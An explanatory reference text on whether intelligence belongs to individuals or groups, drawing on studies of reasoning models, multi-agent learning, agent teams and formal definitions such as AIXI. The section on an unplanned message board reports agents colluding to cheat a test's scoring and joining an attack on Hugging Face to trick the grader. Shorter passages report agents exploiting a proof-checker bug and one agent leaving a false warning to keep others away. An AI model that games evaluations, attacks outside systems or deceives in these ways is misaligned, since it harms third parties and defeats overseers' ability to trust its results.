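An extra agent may add less if a single model can already compare opposing views in its own reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They argue that these models reason well partly because their working resembles a discussion among people with different personalities and expertise.

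Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to several models without reasoning training. They used another AI model to check the written reasoning for signs of conversation, such as a question followed by an answer, a change of viewpoint or a disagreement. After adjusting for length, the share of solutions in which a model answered its own questions was about 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same family without the reasoning training. The checking model also estimated how many voices each solution contained. To test these estimates, the researchers gave it 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual numbers of speakers.

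The researchers then experimented on a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They found a pattern in its internal activity that usually accompanies expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model solved number puzzles. One puzzle was to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be done with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and the model's working became more like a conversation. Suppressing the pattern instead lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

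This shows that the pattern affects reasoning, but not that the model reasons by holding a discussion. Someone working alone might also express surprise on spotting a mistake, and strengthening the pattern led the model to check its results about six more times per puzzle. Kim and colleagues estimate that checking and similar habits explain only about a fifth of the improvement, but the rest need not be social. They chose this pattern because of its link with surprise, and other conversational patterns picked at random helped much less.

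The study's criteria for conversation are easy to meet. It counted "Wait, that can't be right" as a conflict of perspectives, although people often say such things to themselves. The test with human debates shows that the judge can count real speakers, but it doesn't show that the several voices in a model's reasoning are more than a style of writing.

A training experiment is better evidence that the form of a model's reasoning matters. Kim and colleagues first trained small models on either dialogues or monologues that reached correct answers to the same problems, then rewarded them for solving number puzzles. Partway through the puzzle training, the version of one model that had started with dialogues was 40% accurate, compared with 18% for the version that had started with monologues. Another model that had seen neither became more conversational when it was rewarded only for accuracy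 and correct formatting, and it eventually caught up with a version first trained on dialogues.

Kim and colleagues leave open whether the model's reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining such a discussion. Either way, a model seems able to generate some of the criticism that helped Moshman and Geil's students with the card puzzle. But it can't supply information it lacks, as a colleague with different experience could. It also doesn't carry what it has worked out over to the next problem unless someone saves the reasoning or uses it for training.

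### Do agents build on each other's knowledge?

In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, Zhuang (2025) tested whether a group of small language models could improve by learning from each other. In each round, the models solved new problems separately and then checked each other's answers. A solution was kept only if every other model approved it. The group ranked the approved solutions by qualities such as clarity and put the best in a shared store, and each model then trained on the stored solutions. The problems became harder as the models improved.

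Zhuang evaluated the models on four tests of mathematics and science, and each model gained between 8.8 and 18.9 points. The table gives averages for all four models, including results from when Zhuang removed part of the process.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 41.5 |
| Best method that trained each model alone | 50.4 |
| Full group method | 54.8 |
| Group method without the shared store | 49.6 |
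| Group method without ranking for quality | 47.8 |
| Group method without training on the solutions | 45.5 |
| Group method without checking by other models | 37.8 |

Without checks, the AI models learned each other's mistakes and ended up worse than they had started. Lewis and Laland's model suggested that accumulation depends mainly on not losing skills. Zhuang's result suggests that a group also has to be selective about what it keeps.

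The best method for training models alone produced about two thirds of the improvement, and learning as a group added another 4.4 points. Groups that mixed different models improved faster than groups of similar ones, perhaps because similar models miss the same errors. If three models each wrongly approve 30% of bad solutions, a bad solution will get past all three less than 3% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 30% of the time if they always make the same mistakes. The method might work less well in subjects where answers are harder to check.

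*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world with no set task. Twenty agents start on a grid where they have to find food to survive. They can talk to their neighbours, share or steal energy, and have offspring, but none lives longer than 100 steps. They can also leave notes, which others can read, edit or destroy. The language model behind the agents never changes, so a population can keep what it learns only in notes or conversation. The researchers ran eight versions five times each, for up to 3,000 steps. The table shows six of these versions.

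| Version | Average duration in steps | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Agents could not read notes | 2,251 | 3.3 |
| Instructions encouraged creativity | 108 | 9.6 |
| Instructions gave only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Agents remembered 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.8 |
| Plentiful food and 20 steps of memory | 419 | 3.7 |

Agents encouraged to be creative wrote a lot but neglected to find food or have offspring, so their populations soon died out. In the standard version, agents often built on earlier notes. One series began with greetings and offers to cooperate and developed into a detailed plan for sharing energy. The longest chain of notes, each building on an earlier one, averaged 175 links, compared with 102 when food was plentiful. Chains stayed short when agents could not read notes, even though those populations lasted longer and had more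 time to build chains.

Groups also developed rules and roles. Some wrote guides that gave different jobs to agents with different personalities, and one agent offered energy to anyone who reported a new source of food. Agents cooperated much more often than they fought, but one left a false warning that food was scarce in the south to keep others away.

Agents could still establish norms by talking in the version where they could not read notes, and the AI system that analysed the runs found the most norms per community there. *TerraLingua* suggests that these norms did not last because nobody could look them up later, but the number of norms does not show how long each one survived. Groups in this version also showed the least shared memory and division of labour.

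Most of the notes in every version were repetitions or small variations. In the standard version, the AI analyst rated only 0.21% as highly novel. The notes also did not clearly help agents survive. Populations that could not read them lasted longest, perhaps because they had less to process. Mesoudi and Thornton's definition of cumulative culture requires changes to improve performance, and a longer or more elaborate plan is not necessarily better. The experiment is good evidence that agents can build on what earlier agents wrote, but weaker evidence that doing so made them more capable. The agents had also learned about plans, rewards and reference guides from human text, so they did not have to invent them.

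### An unplanned message board

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test began to learn collectively, though no one had asked them to. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings.

The agents were supposed to work separately. One decided that it could not complete its task legitimately and set up a message board that others could reach. More than 50 agents posted within a few hours, and they soon found a way to cheat that worked for the whole test. About 1,200 agents used the board over the following week. Some deliberately ended their own attempts in order to gather information for the rest. The agent that started the board passed its work to another with a larger budget, which then organised much of the research into cheating.

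About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their most common reason was to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked so they could trick it.

These agents produced knowledge, checked it, stored it and passed it on, which are all the parts of collective learning. They also specialised, and some gave up their own chance of success for the group. Nobody had assigned these roles or designed the board for this purpose. Agents evidently can turn one member's discovery into common knowledge within hours, though Naam's doubts about breakthroughs may still be justified. The investigators had no similar group without a message board for comparison, so we can't say how much the board added to what the agents could have done alone.

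The agents also preserved a mistaken belief that the scoring system would reject answers they had obviously cheated to get, and they spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. The Chinese court's dream interpreters likewise preserved a mistake, but for much longer.

Cheating also spread at the simulated mathematics conference that Genewein and colleagues describe, where agents exploited a bug in the proof checker. Some agents objected, just as at least one agent refused to take part in the attack on Hugging Face. Checking kept bad solutions out of the shared store in Zhuang's experiment, but the conference's checker was faulty, so a bad solution could pass and other agents could copy it.

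### Roles and rules

Human institutions use roles and rules to prevent some of these problems. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such roles and rules also work for AI agents. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000.

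Of the 100 patients used to test the program, 28 had sepsis, and treating even 27 of them would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how many patients with sepsis they were willing to miss to save money.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. They ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. The teams caught fewer cases than the single agent. The table shows how much better other arrangements did on average than the basic team.

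| Arrangement | Increase in share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| One agent instead of a team | 24 percentage points |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 |
| Team with a written safety document | 15 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 |
| Team with both a safety lead and a safety document | 32 |

The improvement from the group chat could be due to chance. Several forms of peer review did not reliably help either, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole program. The safety lead was one of the programmers, who was responsible for the finished program and was allowed to change any part of it.

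Agents in the basic teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program, so they found fewer of its failures, and they were less likely to fix the ones they found. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. Srinivasan and colleagues call this "diffusion of responsibility", and it resembles people assuming that someone else has checked the figures. An agent may have good reason to stick to its own part, since changing a colleague's work without permission can also cause harm. But the safety lead could do its own job and protect the patients at the same time.

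More capable models did not consistently avoid the problem. Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, caught 59 percentage points fewer cases as a team than alone. In a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, its gap was 3 points, the smallest of the five models. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the gap in that task.

Which team did better depends on priorities as much as on ability. Catching sepsis conflicted with limiting spending, so a team that missed more cases generally spent less. Someone who cared only about the budget would have preferred the basic team.

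Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that work for different people. In one of their four simulated settings, four to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for everyone's jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent serving all the researchers achieved 64% of the greatest possible value. When each researcher had a separate agent, the group achieved 30% if the agents could send messages and 7% if they could not. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10% as the number of agents rose from four to 16.

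The single agent had the advantage of seeing everyone's requests at once. People who use AI agents can sometimes replace a committee of agents with one agent, whereas a human committee can't merge its members into one person. The people involved may not accept this if they have opposing interests or want to keep information private.

Otherwise, the best rule depended on what had gone wrong. Groups sharing a computing budget did better with a lead agent told to put the most valuable jobs first. With that lead agent, groups serving four or eight researchers outperformed the single agent. When agents made joint bookings and food orders, giving one agent control of the final order made almost no difference. These agents often placed an order before reading messages that others had already sent. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts with Opus 5. Agents honoured the request that the group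 had previously ignored in 73% of reruns when they had to read their messages before ordering, and in 46% when nothing was changed.

In a simulated clinic, each urgent patient had an agent that tried to get an appointment on a full calendar. Many agents offered advice or a later date instead of moving a routine appointment. Clear instructions to book urgent patients the same day and act on information from other callers raised the success rate with Opus 5 from 70.5% to 95.3%. A single agent succeeded 84.3% of the time without these instructions. When agents failed to help a patient, they usually already had enough information to do so, so better communication alone would not have solved the problem.

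Agents may need less of this guidance as models improve. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) writes that he had expected people would need to organise groups of agents carefully, much as they build companies, but that newer models can learn to organise the work themselves. The message board is evidence for this, since its agents divided up a large project without a human manager. But they did so to cheat on a test, and the people running it would have preferred them to work alone.

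## Whether general intelligence is by definition a property of groups

The 1,200 agents on OpenAI's unplanned message board could count as 1,200 AI systems or as one. In *Human organisations as an intuition pump for AI's unit of agency*, Variengien (2026) points out that people already use "an AI" for a trained model, for one copy of it working on a task, and for a character such as Claude that several models share. None of these meanings settles who the other party is when someone makes a deal with an AI. He suggests thinking of groups of cooperating copies as organisations, because people are used to asking what a company values or how much power it has.

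According to the definition claim, intelligence belongs to groups even among humans, and one person's intelligence is a share in a group's. This goes beyond the question of whether a set of copies counts as one agent or a group. The best-known formal definition of intelligence starts from a single agent instead.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter collected about 70 definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes this as one of the closest things researchers have to a consensus. As a formula, it is

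Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*),

where the sum runs over every environment *μ* in a set *E*.

- *π* is the agent, or more exactly its rule for choosing an action after everything it has seen so far.
- *μ* is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
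- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Simpler environments get more weight. One that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 13 bits has a weight of 1/8,192, an eighth as much. An agent that played perfect chess and failed at everything else would score almost zero, since chess is only one of infinitely many environments and describing its rules takes a fairly long program.

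Hutter had already described the agent that gets the highest possible score and named it AIXI. It treats every computable environment as a guess about where it is, and gives more weight to guesses with shorter descriptions. As observations come in, it shifts weight to the guesses that predicted them best. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward over the remaining guesses, including rewards far in the future.

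Suppose two guesses, 10 and 13 bits long, fit everything AIXI has seen. The shorter gets 8/9 of the weight and the longer 1/9. AIXI has to press one of two buttons.

| Button | Reward if the shorter guess is right | Reward if the longer guess is right | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.46 |

AIXI presses B, although A is better under the more likely guess. Other agents can beat AIXI in a particular environment, but Genewein and colleagues explain that none gets a higher weighted average across environments. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can do the full calculation. For the same reason, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure a theoretical definition, unsuitable for testing real agents directly.

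### An agent without a society

The formula contains no term for teachers, ancestors or colleagues. But the environments may include other agents, and Genewein and colleagues note that the full set covers every cooperative task a computer could simulate. An agent that could not negotiate or learn from an expert would score lower on all of these tasks. AIXI models only computable environments and is not itself computable, so it can't model an environment that contains another AIXI. Genewein and colleagues report that a recent extension of the theory deals with this limitation.

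The measure therefore rewards social skill without requiring the agent to belong to a society. But AIXI is a poor guide to whether real agents need each other, because it has unlimited computing power and so has no reason to divide up its work. Legg and Hutter thought adding limited resources to the definition would be "either superfluous, or wrong", but Griffiths uses limits on time, memory and communication to explain why people teach, talk and set up institutions.

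Even AIXI has to learn. Genewein and colleagues say that a trained language model should be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same training data. A new AIXI alone at Cooper Creek would know no more about nardoo than Burke did, though it would make better use of what it observed.

*π* doesn't have to be one body either. A company takes in information and acts on it, so in principle it could have a score too, and we could compare that score with its best employee's.

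### The case for the group

Evans and colleagues think that intelligence has always been social. They write that it is unclear what "human scale" means, since our intelligence is "already a collective property, not an individual one". In their account, each great advance in intelligence came from a new kind of social unit and not from better individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let knowledge accumulate, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate beyond any member's lifetime. They say the Sumerian grain accounts were "functionally more intelligent" than the scribe who kept them. They also cite the conversation-like reasoning of AI models as a sign that good reasoning is social even inside one mind.

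Parts of this history are doubtful. A 2017 study by DeCasien, Williams and Higham compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. Even on Henrich and Muthukrishna's account, brains grew along with culture, so individual brains also improved.

The economist Glen Weyl also rejects the picture of superintelligence as a future machine, and argues that it already exists in human societies. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, predict instead that AGI may arrive as a society of agents that can do more together than any one model can. Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, quotes their remark that an agent "appears singular, but is a multitude", because it temporarily combines models, memories and tools. Bratton and his colleagues expect much of the intelligence to lie in the rules and procedures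 that connect these parts, and think it matters little whether a person, a machine or a group fills a given role. Neely, who advises companies on AI, agrees as far as the quality of the work is concerned, but wants a named person to be responsible for the whole system.

Someone can accept this prediction and still think that individuals are intelligent. Legg himself co-wrote *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), which argues that tests of single AI systems miss much of AI's economic effect, since that effect also depends on how well agents coordinate. This is compatible with Legg's measure, because a capable agent can have little effect on an economy that is badly organised to use it.

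### From the individual definition to the group

In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026), a lawyer in New Delhi, starts from a definition of individual intelligence and tries to show that general intelligence is a property of groups. Bakshi draws on Legg and Hutter to define general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain, given enough time and information. The paper lists 23 requirements for such an intelligence. According to Bakshi, several of them show that even a single intelligence depends on a group to pass on knowledge, maintain institutions and give its members suitable incentives.

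Humans are the only clear example of general intelligence, as Bakshi admits, so it is easy to mistake a human habit for a universal requirement. To guard against this, Bakshi keeps an item on the list only if a system without it would fail in some substantial range of domains. This is the right test, but a researcher who has only humans to study can't easily run it. Bakshi also requires support from at least two independent fields, chosen from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. This helps less than it seems to, because anthropology, law and economics all study humans and could agree because they share the same error.

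The definition also makes the conclusion harder to reach. Teachers, libraries and journals are useful largely because they save learners time and give them information. If we assume that a learner has enough of both, we also assume a source for them, which could be a society, a very long life or a great many sensors.

Even if intelligence requires every item on the list, it might still be a property of individuals. A pupil who needed a teacher to become intelligent may still be the one who is intelligent.

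### Notebooks and collectives

Philosophers have also questioned whether a mind is contained within the head. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Inga, who remembers that a museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he looks up the address in a notebook he always carries, and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind. They allow that one partner in a very close couple could play the notebook's role for the other.

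Clark and Chalmers set strict conditions: Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts it without checking. Most of what people get from society fails at least one of these conditions. A reader has to go and find a library book, for example, and may well doubt what it says. The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa deny that even the notebook is part of Otto's mind. They call it a fallacy to conclude that something is part of a mind because the mind relies on it. Even if Clark and Chalmers are right that Otto's mind extends beyond his brain, it is still one person's mind.

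In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom counts a group of minds as one of three forms that superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence thinks like a person but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing system, and it does best on problems that divide easily into parts. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and far cleverer, much as people are cleverer than chimpanzees. A thousand chimpanzees could not prove a theorem together, though they could search a forest faster than one person.

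Bostrom thinks of firms, academic communities and whole countries as ways of increasing intelligence. But he describes collective superintelligence as made up of lesser minds, so he needs both individual and group intelligence. He also measures superintelligence against what exists now. He thinks humanity's combined intelligence could already be approaching superintelligence if the baseline were the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago. Much of his apparent disagreement with Weyl therefore comes from comparing societies with different things.

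Genewein and colleagues set a high standard for superintelligence so that they don't have to separate individuals from collectives. A superintelligence has to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and it may itself consist of millions of copies. The definition fixes a date because people become more capable as their tools and textbooks improve. Without a fixed date, people could in theory match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer.

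### Definitions and values

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that no definition of general intelligence can be neutral. They compare intelligence with health, because calling someone healthy both describes their condition and judges it to be good. A definition of AGI therefore depends partly on what the people who write it think is worth doing. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI by whether it outperforms humans at most "economically valuable work", which leaves out unpaid work such as caring for a parent. Legg and Hutter's measure scores an agent on how well it achieves goals, not on whether it can tell which goals are worth having.

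Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also distinguish who has the intelligence from whether other agents are present during the test. The two are easy to confuse because in most AI tests, one system works alone.

| | No outsiders involved | Outsiders involved |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent gets the score** | A student solves the card puzzle alone | A diplomat negotiates a treaty |
| **A group gets the score** | A team solves visual puzzles | A company competes in a market |

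Evidence that intelligent people are good with others does not show that their intelligence is a property of the group. A diplomat's skill, for example, is social but can still be a property of the individual diplomat.

Legg and Hutter's formula also depends on a choice, even though it looks like the best candidate for a neutral definition. The length of the shortest program for an environment depends on the programming language. Mathematicians often ignore this because switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits, but in this formula an extra 40 bits divides an environment's weight by about a trillion. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI behave very badly, and concludes that the measure is "entirely subjective". Social skill would dominate the score in a language where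 environments full of other agents have short programs, but would hardly matter in another language.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are therefore right even about the most mathematical definition available. But once people have agreed, based on their values, on the tasks and on who gets the score, whether a lone agent can do those tasks is a question of fact.

### A mathematician alone

An ability learned from other people does not necessarily continue to depend on them. The case for the group view relies heavily on the fact that people learned to count, read and argue from others, which makes these abilities seem to belong to society. A trained mathematician is a good test of whether such abilities still need society, because we can imagine taking other people away from her one step at a time.

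She might first move to a remote house with a large library, where she could still prove theorems. Andrew Wiles did something similar when he worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years, mostly alone and in secret. After he announced his proof in 1993, a referee's questions exposed a serious gap he had missed, and he needed about a year and the help of a former student, Richard Taylor, to repair it.

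Without the library, she would have to rely on memory. Jean-Victor Poncelet, a French officer, had to do this after the Russians captured him during Napoleon's retreat from Moscow in 1812. He spent more than a year as a prisoner in Saratov without his books. There he reconstructed the geometry he had learned as a student in Paris and developed new ideas that became the basis of projective geometry. He no longer needed his teachers, though he could not have done this without their earlier instruction.

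The result is different if we ask her to keep a whole field advancing for a century, because she will die before the century ends. If the field needs 50 people at a time, that adds up to 5,000 person-years of work, and one career provides about 45 of them. Other people would have to check her proofs, learn what she knew and take over. If she lived for 5,000 years, she would not need successors, but she would still have nobody to catch her mistakes.

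She is a general problem-solver in all three situations. Her intelligence does not disappear when she is alone, as it would if it were only a share in a group's intelligence. But she can't do everything her profession can. The test therefore counts against the definition claim and supports the achievement claim.

Defenders of the group view can reply that even a prisoner working on a proof with no books or colleagues is not really alone. She thinks in a language and notation that other people invented, and she plays the part of a critic when she looks for holes in her proof. This may describe her thinking well. But if she counts as thinking socially, then everyone does, and we can no longer use the claim to work out what a person or machine would be unable to do alone.

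The same distinction applies to AI. In *Agentic AI is myth set in motion*, Farrell (2026) calls AI a "condensate of human culture" and denies that it is becoming an individual intelligence. Yet anyone with enough hardware can download DeepSeek-R1 and run it without an internet connection. It would still solve the same mathematics problems if the people whose writing it learned from stopped writing.

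An agent can also need a group for something it already knows how to do. Near land, for example, an experienced navigator working alone has too little time to do every job needed to fix the ship's position, so the ability to fix it in time belongs to the group. Groups can therefore have abilities that none of their members has, though members also have abilities they can use alone.

### Words and facts

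Experiments could in principle settle some of these disagreements, but others would remain even if everyone agreed about what people and machines can do.

| Disagreement | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Are 1,200 cooperating copies one AI or many? | Deciding what to count |
| Are societies already superintelligent? | Deciding what to compare them with |
| Is someone who argues with herself thinking socially? | Deciding what "social" means |
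| Does a trained system lose abilities when it works alone? | Testing it with and without others |
| Can one system match a group that uses the same amount of computation? | Giving both the same tasks |
| Can a learner become generally intelligent without inheriting knowledge? | Training one without human data |

The choice of words can still have consequences. Neely's worry about responsibility is one example, because a regulator has to know whom to hold to account when a network of agents does harm. But people sometimes define their terms in a way that makes a factual claim hard to disprove. Bratton and colleagues predict that AGI may arrive as a society of agents. This looks like a factual claim that could turn out to be wrong, but almost any AGI would confirm it if any model with a memory and some tools counts as "a multitude". To make the prediction testable, they would have to say what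 would count as a single system.

Genewein and colleagues consider defining a system as superintelligent if it does equally well with and without a large group of human helpers. They decided against this definition, partly because it sets the bar even higher and partly because people would still have to direct the system toward results they find worthwhile. The definition would directly test whether a system still needs humans, but a system could meet it and still depend on other AI systems.

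Training a learner without human data would be the most informative of these experiments, because it would test the development claim outside our species. AlphaZero succeeded in a narrow version of this experiment, limited to board games. Nobody has produced a generally intelligent machine this way, and AI developers have had little reason to try because so much human text was available.

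## Which costs come from human biology and which face any learner

No one has yet trained a general learner without human data, but we can still examine the costs of collective learning one at a time. Many follow from what Griffiths describes as human limits on time, computation and communication, and others arise because people want different things. We can sort these costs by imagining minds that engineers could copy exactly, that could share experience at high bandwidth, and that all had the same goals. The costs such minds would avoid come from human biology, and those that remained would probably face any learner.

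The table sorts the main costs this way. It is this reference's own analysis, not a published finding.

| Cost | Would these minds still face it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Growing up | No | A new copy starts with everything the original knew |
| Teaching each newcomer | No | Engineers copy the knowledge instead |
| Conflicts of interest | No | Everyone wants the same thing |
| Losing skills when experts die | Mostly not | Backups last as long as someone looks after them |
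| Learning enough to make discoveries | In part | One copy can learn for all, but it still has to learn |
| Specialising | In part | A larger memory postpones the need, but dividing a job still saves time |
| Coordinating | In part | Nobody shirks, but copies still have to combine their results |
| Searching, experimenting and checking | Yes | The difficulty is in the problem, not the learner |
| Staying different enough to catch mistakes | Yes | Copying makes this harder |
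| Energy and equipment | Yes | Every copy needs a computer |

### Copying and sharing

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow as hardware improves. AI systems can take in information faster, think faster and hold more in memory. Engineers can also move them between computers, copy them perfectly and let them share what they learn. A copy includes the system's memories as well as its program, like copying a person's lifetime of experience along with their DNA. Engineers can also pause a copy and restart it when they need it. The Polar Inuit had no such way to preserve a kayak maker's skills through the epidemic.

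Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, traces the advantage to how hardware stores knowledge. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) summarises a talk in which he contrasted two kinds of computer. One uses low-power analogue circuits and learns to exploit the quirks of its own components. What it learns works only on that machine and is lost when the machine breaks. A new machine can learn to imitate the old one's outputs, but Hinton calls this slow and painful. Brains have the same problem because no two people's neurons are wired alike. One person's connection strengths would be useless in someone else's head, even if we could read them.

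The other kind is digital, and every machine runs the same program in exactly the same way. Many machines can therefore use the same weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Each copy trains on different data and calculates a change to each weight, and then all the copies apply the average change. For example, if a weight is 0.50, three copies might calculate changes of +0.06, +0.02 and −0.02. The average is +0.02, so the weight becomes 0.52 in all three. Each copy has then learned something from the data the other copies trained on.

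CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes Hinton as saying that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits this way. At a rough estimate of 100 bits a second for speech, a person would need more than 300 years to communicate that much. According to the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton considers digital copies millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information. He gives this as one reason why large chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person.

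This method works only for copies of the same network because, as Genewein and colleagues note, systems need to be alike to share the raw results of learning. Different systems have to exchange records of what they did, and a record may leave out the reason for a decision. A medical AI might read that a doctor gave a patient antibiotics but not see the laboratory result that prompted the treatment. It could then learn to prescribe antibiotics to anyone who looks similar, whether or not they have an infection.

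Averaging can also dilute rare lessons. If only one copy in 1,000 meets an unusual case, its proposed change counts for a thousandth of the average unless developers give it more weight.

Some machines might be no better than brains at passing on what they have learned. *Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that AGI may need computation that is inseparable from its hardware, in which case each new machine would have to learn from older ones. This requirement looks doubtful, given how much digital systems already do. But Genewein and colleagues say that analogue computation could in principle use less energy, so developers might one day accept slow teaching to save energy.

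### Spreading the cost of training

Copying lets developers pay for an education once and use it many times. If training costs *F* and running one copy costs *c*, each of *n* copies costs

*F*/*n* + *c*.

The table shows the first part of this sum for a training run that costs $1 billion.

| Number of copies | Training cost per copy |
|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion |
| 1,000 | $1 million |
| 1,000,000 | $1,000 |
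| 1,000,000,000 | $1 |

The cost of educating people does not fall this way. If educating one person costs $100,000, educating a million costs $100 billion, 100 times as much as the training run. With these figures, training the AI system is cheaper than teaching people once there are more than 10,000 learners. Textbooks spread some of the cost of human teaching, because an author writes a textbook once for many readers, but each reader still has to study it.

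Unlike the cost of training, running costs grow with the number of copies. If each copy costs $5,000 to run, a million copies cost $5 billion, five times the cost of training them. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of four each year. If that continued, running a copy would cost about $5 after five years, though developers might spend the savings on larger models.

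Knowledge also goes out of date. If developers trained the system from scratch every year for ten years, the training cost per copy, spread over a million copies, would be $10,000 instead of $1,000. If each yearly update cost a tenth as much as the original training, it would be $1,900. Genewein and colleagues say that today's models still have a limited ability to keep learning after training, so cheap updates are not guaranteed.

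The savings are also much smaller for knowledge that few copies need. If training a system to repair a rare machine costs $1 million and only 20 copies ever do the work, the training costs $50,000 per copy.

### Search, experiments and checking

More copies can search faster, but the number of possibilities often grows faster than the speed of the search. A recipe with 20 steps and ten ways of doing each step has 100 billion billion versions. A billion copies that each tested 1,000 versions a second could try them all in about three years. Each additional step multiplies the work by ten, so a 30-step recipe would take more than 30 billion years. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute force fails in virtually every realistic problem, including chess, and that breakthroughs come from better ways of deciding where to look. Copies can share such an idea almost instantly, but only after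 one of them has thought of it.

Experiments take time no matter how many minds are working on them. A thousand copies of Wills could each have eaten nardoo prepared differently and compared notes, which might have revealed the value of washing it, but they would still have had to wait weeks to see who got ill. A million AI systems could run many five-year drug trials at once if they had enough patients, but four trials that each depend on the previous one's result would still take 20 years.

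Genewein and colleagues include this delay among the fundamental limits on any superintelligence. An accurate simulation can avoid it, but they say systems such as the weather, living organisms and economies may be too complex to simulate precisely enough.

They also describe an "evaluation problem". Developers need tests of general ability that they can scale up quickly and that still work when an AI system is more capable than people. Without such tests, AI systems that improve themselves may stall or get worse. Lean solves most of this problem for mathematical proofs, but many subjects have nothing like it.

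In those subjects, making more copies can just shift the limit from producing results to checking them. If a million copies each produce one result a day, and an expert needs an hour to check each result, checking them all will take 125,000 experts working eight-hour days. Copies could check each other's work instead, but they are likely to miss the mistakes they would have made themselves.

### Links and layers

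A group of *n* members has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links between pairs, which is nearly 500 billion for a million copies. Averaging avoids most of these links, because each copy can send its changes to a central computer and get the average back. But the central computer may receive the changes too slowly. If each copy sends a trillion bits and the central computer can receive a billion bits a second, collecting the changes from a million copies will take nearly 32 years.

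The copies could instead report in groups of ten and pass each group's average up to the next level. Six levels would be enough, and collecting everything would take about 17 hours. Real data centres have much faster connections, but Genewein and colleagues note that the time spent moving data between chips can still become the main limit as models grow. Machines may therefore need layers for much the same reason large companies do.

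AI agents would probably need fewer institutions than people do. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee. Copies with the same goals would also need no contracts to stop them cheating each other. But they could still leave work undone. The agents in Srinivasan's teams shared a task, yet often failed to check the finished program.

Hierarchy can help even someone who works alone. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who each make watches with 1,000 parts. If Tempus stops to answer the telephone, his unfinished watch falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses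 only the unit he is working on. With a 1% chance of interruption at each part, Tempus places about 2.3 million parts for every watch he finishes, and Hora only about 1,200. Simon concluded that complex systems evolve much faster when they have stable parts, which would explain why so many of them are hierarchies.

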